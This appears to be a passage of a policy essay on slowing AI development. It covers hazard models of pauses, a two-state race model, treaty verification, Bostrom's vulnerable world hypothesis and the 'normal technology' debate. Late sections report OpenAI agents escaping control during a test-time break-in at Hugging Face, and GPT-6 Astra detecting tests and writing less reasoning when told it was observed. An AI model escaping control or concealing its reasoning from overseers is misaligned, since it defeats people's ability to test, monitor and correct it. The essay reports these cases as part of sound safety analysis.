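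Slowing down increases the total state hazard, because people live with each model for longer, but it doesn't change the step hazard. Suppose a series of models takes ten months to develop, with a state hazard of 1 percent a month and a total step hazard of 0.2. The hazards add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26 percent. If the same progress takes 20 months, the sum is 0.4 and the chance rises to 33 percent.

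Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if they use the time to reduce the hazards. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds this effect with a quantity *S*, the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard rate at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−*S*).

Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the danger from the current model and from every later one.

### Gan's model of a cap and a deadline

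Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard, as in the AI Futures Project's fourth option, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months compared with full speed. The delay is limited because a rival country might need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan's scenario takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30. The minimum time for safety research follows in four steps:

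1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each.
2. Safety research must therefore reduce the final hazard by a factor of about 57. This requires *S* to reach log 57, or about 4.05.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, *S* grows by about 0.236 a month, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months.
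4. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months.

That fits within the 30 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, even 30 months of full effort would not be enough, and no policy could keep both promises. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the company must also spend some of its computing power on building the models.

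Under one policy that comes close to this limit, a company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develops its models on the original 18-month schedule. Computing power quadruples during the first year, so development takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

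If productivity is exactly 69 percent of the assumed level, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the assumed level, it leaves 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of five-year value because they receive no service for 30 months. A regulator confident of the assumed productivity could choose a version with 7.5 months of initial research, under which customers lose only about 4 percent but the risk is 8 percent.

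The total risk can be large even if the hazard stays below a monthly ceiling. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policies above have a much lower total risk because their hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan suggests that a limit on the total hazard would control the risk more directly.

### When to pause

Three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable and improve fastest. But pausing only then means living longer with a model that is already dangerous.

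Gan first considers a 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. A pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The early model is fairly safe, and computing power grows during the pause, so the company later gets through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the danger of waiting outweighs this gain.

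The limit of month 13 applies only if safety research achieves nothing. At the assumed productivity, a pause stops helping somewhere between months 14.8 and 16.7. The later limit applies when the company moves its research computing power to safety during the pause. (This second calculation leaves out the faster progress after a pause.)

The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, because more capable AI systems could help with safety research. For a similar reason, Bostrom recommended a pause after AGI exists. Gan finds that the best timing depends on how the productivity of safety research changes and how much of its results apply to later models. If productivity stays constant and the results apply fully, the pause should begin immediately. If productivity triples by the end and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best 12-month pause begins in month 9 and lowers the risk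 by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. The difference is small in this example, so choosing the wrong date would do less harm than not pausing at all.

Gan also compared several rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | Falls by 15 to 71 percentage points |
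| Early pause with more safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Delay before using models in AI research | Between a 36-point fall and a 12-point rise |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Between a 74-point fall and a 24-point rise |

A ceiling, the option that the AI Futures Project considers ideal, has both the best and the worst result in the table. It slows development late, when waiting is dangerous, and can take far too long if safety research is weak. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a ceiling would delay development by 25 months. Rules that start safety research early are more reliable, although their best result is slightly worse.

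All of these figures rest on forecasters' judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year a rival would need "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The productivity of safety research, on which everything else depends, is even less certain. Gan derived it from the group's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40 percent, and treated that regulation as equivalent to a one-year pause.

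Other forecasters give much lower risks, including the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts and a group, mentioned by Gan, that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. In the model, a lower starting risk leaves the required productivity unchanged only if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. The 17.2-month figure should therefore not guide any real timetable. A more useful result is that a regulator cannot promise both safety and a short delay without evidence that safety research works, which is a reason to start measuring how well it works.

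### The race between states

In the Gan model, the foreign rival is a fixed deadline, but a rival government can also change its plans. Critics of a moratorium (an agreed halt) say each government will keep developing AI whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this is true only under some conditions, and that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest.

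A simplified version of their model has two equally strong states. A state that wins the race safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 0. Both lose *C* if superintelligence escapes control. If both pause and put safety first, each has an even chance of eventually winning. A state that races alone always reaches superintelligence first, but with a 15 percent chance of disaster. If both race, the total chance of disaster is about 28 percent. The table gives the average result for the state that is choosing.

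| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.28*C* |

Whatever its rival does, a state does better to race if *C* is below about 2.3 and to pause if *C* is above about 2.8, where the danger added by a second racer outweighs the chance of winning. Between those values, each state should match the other's choice. Both would prefer a joint pause, but each has to trust the other to keep to it.

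Losing control therefore needs to be only about three times as bad as winning is good for pausing to be clearly better, a condition easily met if losing control could mean extinction. But the result depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. If governments put the risk from each racer at 1 percent, *C* would have to be about 50 before pausing was clearly better. A government can refuse a moratorium without being reckless by its own estimate, so evidence about the risk may do more to change its mind than appeals for cooperation.

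The paper also considers states of unequal strength. A leader likely to win anyway may prefer to pause, while the weaker state sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Agreement is easier if the loser would still share in the benefits. It is also easier if nobody is sure who would win, since a confident leader and a desperate follower both have reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues point to polls and experts' statements as signs that people are taking the danger more seriously. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such concern helps only if governments come to share it, and Trump's position in September suggests that the US government was not concerned enough to slow down. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper had not been peer-reviewed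 when it appeared in May.

### What a treaty would need

Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Favaro and Clark compared this to arms control but expected verification to be harder. A missile silo has a recognisable shape, whereas a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers.

Frontier training needs very large numbers of expensive advanced chips together, and inspectors can count them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor how countries regulate frontier AI, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. It also proposes an agreement that would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also carry out frontier training in a joint project.

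This plan gives most countries a strong reason to join, since they cannot make such chips themselves. That reason is weaker for a country that can, and China is trying to become one. Determining how people use the chips is also harder than counting them. Gan thinks inspectors can distinguish training from serving customers, but will find it harder to tell safety research from capability research.

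In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. The think tank IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods. This would make a pause possible sooner if both countries wanted one, without committing either to it.

The usual objection to acting before there is a treaty is that China would catch up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. A national slowdown would shorten that lead, but probably by less than one month for every month of delay. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, and may also steal algorithms or whole models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. This argument weakens as Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

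If factories keep making chips while a treaty holds back training, AI could make the sudden leap that Bostrom feared when the treaty ends. In Gan's model, faster progress after an initial pause is an advantage, because people spend less time with each dangerous AI system. That result assumes doubling the speed only doubles the step hazard per month. If a sudden leap is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, the accumulated computing power could cancel the benefit of the pause. A treaty could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production, or by letting companies resume training gradually.

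### Advancing protective technologies first

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up those that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them, so that the protection is ready first. Bostrom called this differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). For example, a society might develop better vaccines and ways to detect new diseases before AI makes it easy to design a virus, or repair its most important software before AI agents can attack it with little effort.

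Differential development needs only a temporary lead, so it can succeed even if von Neumann was right that nobody can keep useful and harmful subjects apart for long. If AI finds a weakness in an encryption method, banks and governments need enough time to replace the method before criminals can exploit it. Once they have replaced it, knowledge of the weakness does much less harm.

In Gan's model, the purest example is a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. Customers have less computing power, but the rule causes no delay, so a rival gains nothing, and if the safety research fails, the risk is no higher than before. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety and security follows the same principle, although some of them had been working on making its models more capable.

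The main difficulty is knowing which research is protective. Training models to follow people's instructions began partly as safety research, but it made chatbots useful enough to attract huge investment. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to fix the flaws or to exploit them. The AI Futures Project proposes publishing safety research, which would prevent one company from keeping the advantage to itself but would also give attackers the results.

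Better vaccines and secure software would help against many threats, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, but they would help less against a system that could find ways around every defence people had thought of. The protective technology for that danger is a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and researchers do not know how long it will take to develop one.

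## What the cases share and where they differ

Each proposal to slow AI assumes that AI resembles an older technology that people did or did not control. The table compares the main cases.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Trinity test | Colliders | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Better engines | Safe refrigerators | A new weapon in wartime | Knowledge of physics | Insulin, vaccines, enzymes | Proofs, software, faster research |
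| Harm | Heart disease, lower intelligence | Ozone loss | Burning atmosphere (feared) | Destruction of the Earth (feared) | Epidemic (feared) | Break-ins; extinction (feared) |
| Warning before use | Yes, months before | No | Yes, three years before | Yes, shortly before | Yes | Yes, decades before |
| Speed of spread | 90% of US petrol in about 15 years | Worldwide over four decades | A single test | One machine at a time | Many laboratories within a few years | New models reach millions of users at once; work changes slowly |
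| Can people undo the harm? | They can end exposure, but many injuries last | Yes, over decades | No | No | Only if they contain an outbreak | Yes so far; perhaps not after losing control |
| Substitutes | Yes, but Ethyl could not profit from them | Yes, from the same producers | None | Cosmic rays, for some questions | Animal insulin, safer experiments | Narrower AI, for some purposes |
| Who could stop it | Each country, at home | No country alone | The US government | The laboratory or its funders | Each country, at home | No company or country alone |

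None of the older technologies clearly sped up its own progress. Genetic engineering comes closest, because engineered microbes make enzymes that biologists use in further experiments, but people still plan and run those experiments. There is growing evidence that AI is speeding up its own progress. METR, using unpublished data from Anthropic, guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an article on the economics blog Noahpinion. The article also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, the acceleration could fade.

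CFCs came into wide use before scientists had studied their effects. Leaded petrol was the subject of early warnings, but it still spread before governments regulated it. Biologists largely avoided the problem by pausing their experiments until they had agreed on precautions. AI is at least partly ahead of study or regulation, as the July break-in showed.

No single country could protect the ozone layer, and none can stop frontier AI. The US government alone could have cancelled the Trinity test, but it could not have stopped every other country from building nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Similarly, a country can close its own genetic engineering laboratories, but an epidemic could still start in another country's. AI is therefore the only one of these technologies that may be running away in all three senses, while colliders are not running away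 in any of them.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

People study these cases because the technologies frightened someone or did great harm, so the cases cannot show whether technology in general runs away. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks whether continued invention will eventually produce something that devastates civilization. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that draws it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has escaped a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

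His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed students would have guessed the reason. No one could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,300 such people today.

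The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
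2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People have a wide range of motives. Many act for money or power, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

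A black ball could do its damage in four ways:

- It could make mass destruction easy for individuals, as in the example of the homemade bomb.
- It could give powerful states a reason to cause destruction. If a country could safely destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, each side would be tempted to attack before the other did.
- It could reward millions of people for small harms that add up. CFCs without a treaty might have come close.
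- It could have a hidden flaw, so that a well-coordinated world would choose to use it and die by accident. Bostrom's example is a collider that makes strangelets.

An AI disaster could belong to the second group even if nobody wanted it. Bostrom puts an accident in this group when rivalry drives people to take a known risk. This might have happened in 1945 if the physicists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere but feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In that case, the rivals would have needed an agreement as well as better calculations.

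### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports holding back particularly dangerous lines of research and developing protective technologies first.

Changing people's motives would not help much against weapons that anyone could use. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilization if enough people were willing to use it, and the number required could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 8,300 willing people, the chance of devastation is log₁₀ 8,300 divided by 5, or 78 percent. Halving the number of willing people lowers the chance only to 72 percent.

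That leaves two remedies: much better policing and much stronger global governance. For policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would require a world institution or one dominant superpower that could stop states from using a black-ball technology.

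Both would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days, so waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. One compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, although a government could later turn it against its citizens.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether the remedies are worth having overall. He admits that they could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. If a bad regime captured a world government, no outside country would be left to show a better way.

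A worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end, which would make it an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would be horrifying, but the survivors could rebuild. If the surveillance system had to run for 300 years with a 0.1 percent chance of capture each year, the chance of tyranny at some point would be 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26 percent. The system could therefore do more harm than it prevents unless the black ball is both likely and close to unrecoverable.

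States may also be the wrong institutions to control dangerous technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on an effective altruism forum, disputes that state surveillance would help even if the urn does contain black balls. The history of weapons gives this doubt some support, because governments built the nuclear arsenals and the largest biological weapons programmes. Bostrom himself notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. Stronger domestic control would do little to protect against a weapon that states themselves are tempted to use, and it might make things worse.

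Another problem is that nobody can see the colour of a ball before drawing it, and experts have erred in both directions. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Lovelock saw no conceivable hazard in CFCs, while the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research worried about experiments that mostly proved harmless. Bostrom imagines that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. The clue is sometimes good, as with an easier way to enrich uranium, which would clearly help people who want to build bombs. It is much weaker for a general-purpose technology such as AI.

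The hypothesis is also hard to disprove, since a century without a black ball doesn't rule one out in the next. But history so far is some evidence against it. Devastation as Bostrom defines it leaves most people alive, so survivors would remember if an invention had ever devastated the whole world. None has, which suggests that black balls were rare among past inventions.

### Technologies that people held back

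AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has looked for valuable technologies that people gave up for the sake of others. A single example would show that a useful technology can be stopped. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case if somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not affect them directly. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. They then choose the promising ones and record how much value people gave up and why.

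Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases for the project: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has held back even research on geoengineering. Several countries have banned nuclear power or made it far more expensive through safety rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, challenge trials might have brought vaccines sooner, but ethical objections kept researchers from using them until ordinary trials had succeeded.

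In 2023, his colleague Richard Korzekwa drew some lessons from the three cases. The value at stake ran from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, although it was unclear how much any one party could have captured. Social disapproval was a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable rules backed it. Scientists seemed to have the most influence early on, before a technology had customers and investors.

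These cases refute Kurzweil's claim in its strongest form, because people did hold back valuable technologies. They do not show how often this happens, since the project chose examples that looked promising. Restraint can also be temporary. Belgium decided in 2003 to phase out nuclear power but repealed that decision in 2025. Successful restraint is not always wise either. If reactors had replaced more coal-fired power stations, fewer people would have died from air pollution.

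The lesson is hard to apply to AI because the incentives are different. An AI company can charge for a better model, whereas nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. Countries that gave up nuclear power did not hand their rivals a military advantage. The United States restrained the useful application of nuclear technology by making reactors expensive, but it kept the dangerous one, with thousands of warheads. Companies cancel AI products because of cost, complaints or legal risk, but they can still go on to develop more capable models.

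AI should be easier to resist in one respect. The project counts only restraint for the sake of others, but a misaligned superintelligence would also kill the people who built it. A developer who believes this has a selfish reason to stop that a utility company considering a reactor lacks. This does not deter developers who consider the danger remote or think a rival will build the system anyway.

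### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see much less need for extraordinary restraint. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

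Their argument depends on how long it takes for a new capability to affect society. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk Narayanan gave at a machine-learning conference in July, describes four stages:

1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products.
3. Early users learn how to work with those products.
4. Organizations, laws and jobs adapt to the technology.

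The last stage takes decades. When factory owners first had electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a worker needed it, and to redesign factories around assembly lines. Narayanan expects something similar for AI, and thinks this stage has barely begun even in programming.

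He also distinguishes an agent's capability from its reliability. An agent that completes 70 percent of tasks might always succeed at the same 70 percent, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which makes it much less useful. Narayanan's team tested models from three leading companies released over about two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

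Slow adoption gives people time to respond. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it, so governments should worry less about how fast models improve and more about how people use them. The two recommend resilience, the ability to notice harm and recover quickly, because they think nobody can predict AI's social effects well enough to prevent every harm. They point out that the widely feared use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while the psychological harm some chatbots caused surprised most observers.

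The guide treats the economic and safety arguments as separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The economic argument has held up better. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from late 2026, says that mainstream businesses are still adopting AI slowly. But some barriers to adoption can be removed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then made the choice of model automatic, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically.

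The safety argument has fared worse. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the model behind most of the attack, so slow adoption offered no protection. The guide also claims that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this does not seem particularly hard. OpenAI was trying to control its agents this way when they escaped. Hugging Face recovered, which supports the case for resilience. But resilience is enough only if the external limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would stop AI from doing irreversible harm.

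### Replies and later changes

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that the main question is whether AI will learn to improve itself. If it does, past rates of adoption may be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design will not remove them. A new medicine, for example, would still need years of clinical trials. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine overnight, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because an AI system that ignored people's wishes would act without a regulator's approval.

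Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow and that test scores can overstate usefulness, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan seems to expect, within a few decades, AI systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and calls "normal" an odd name for that. Audrey Watters, a critic of technology in education, treats the word as a rhetorical choice and rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). A normal technology can also do terrible damage, as leaded petrol did when it was in ordinary use for half a century.

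Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their view. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with each system building a better successor. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He did not expect one soon because AI is much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check than at creative work, where it seemed nowhere close to the great discoveries of human science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later is some evidence against his claim about great discoveries, but it also fits his claim about checkable tasks, since Lean could check every step.

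In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He seemed more worried about one possibility in a later post, which commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. He argued that automating individual tasks is not an intelligence explosion, because people still do the work that connects those tasks. But he warned that people could lose their influence over AI if the whole process ran without them, and he considered such full automation a better target for regulation than computing power. Amodei's proposed waiting period has a similar aim, so people who disagree deeply about superintelligence can still support the same rule.

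### Where AI differs from the older cases

Some differences strengthen the argument for special care. AI models can change their behaviour when people examine them, whereas lead and CFCs had fixed properties. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a chemical.

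AI researchers also have nothing like the calculations and cosmic-ray evidence that reassured physicists. Because AI has so many uses, no single substitute could replace it as HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators.

AI companies also face stronger competition than the biologists of 1974 did, since companies that wait risk losing customers, investors and their best researchers. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

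Other differences weaken the argument. People began to worry about intelligent machines decades before anyone built a capable one, which did not happen with CFCs. Researchers can also detect some failures quickly. Hugging Face announced the July break-in within days, while researchers took more than fifty years to establish the effect of lead on children's intelligence. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers in minutes, but CFCs stay in the air for decades. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies.

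Frontier AI also depends on advanced chips that only a few companies can make. As with the CFC industry, this gives governments more control over supply than they had over gene splicing, which many ordinary laboratories could do.

Finally, slowing frontier AI development would take away much less than a ban on an older technology did. Drivers had to give up leaded petrol, but 80,000 Hours notes that people could keep using today's AI models if companies stopped building stronger ones. Companies could also keep selling those models during a pause, much as DuPont could sell its substitutes for CFCs. But the CFC ban made those substitutes more valuable, whereas an AI company's existing models lose customers as soon as a rival releases a better one.
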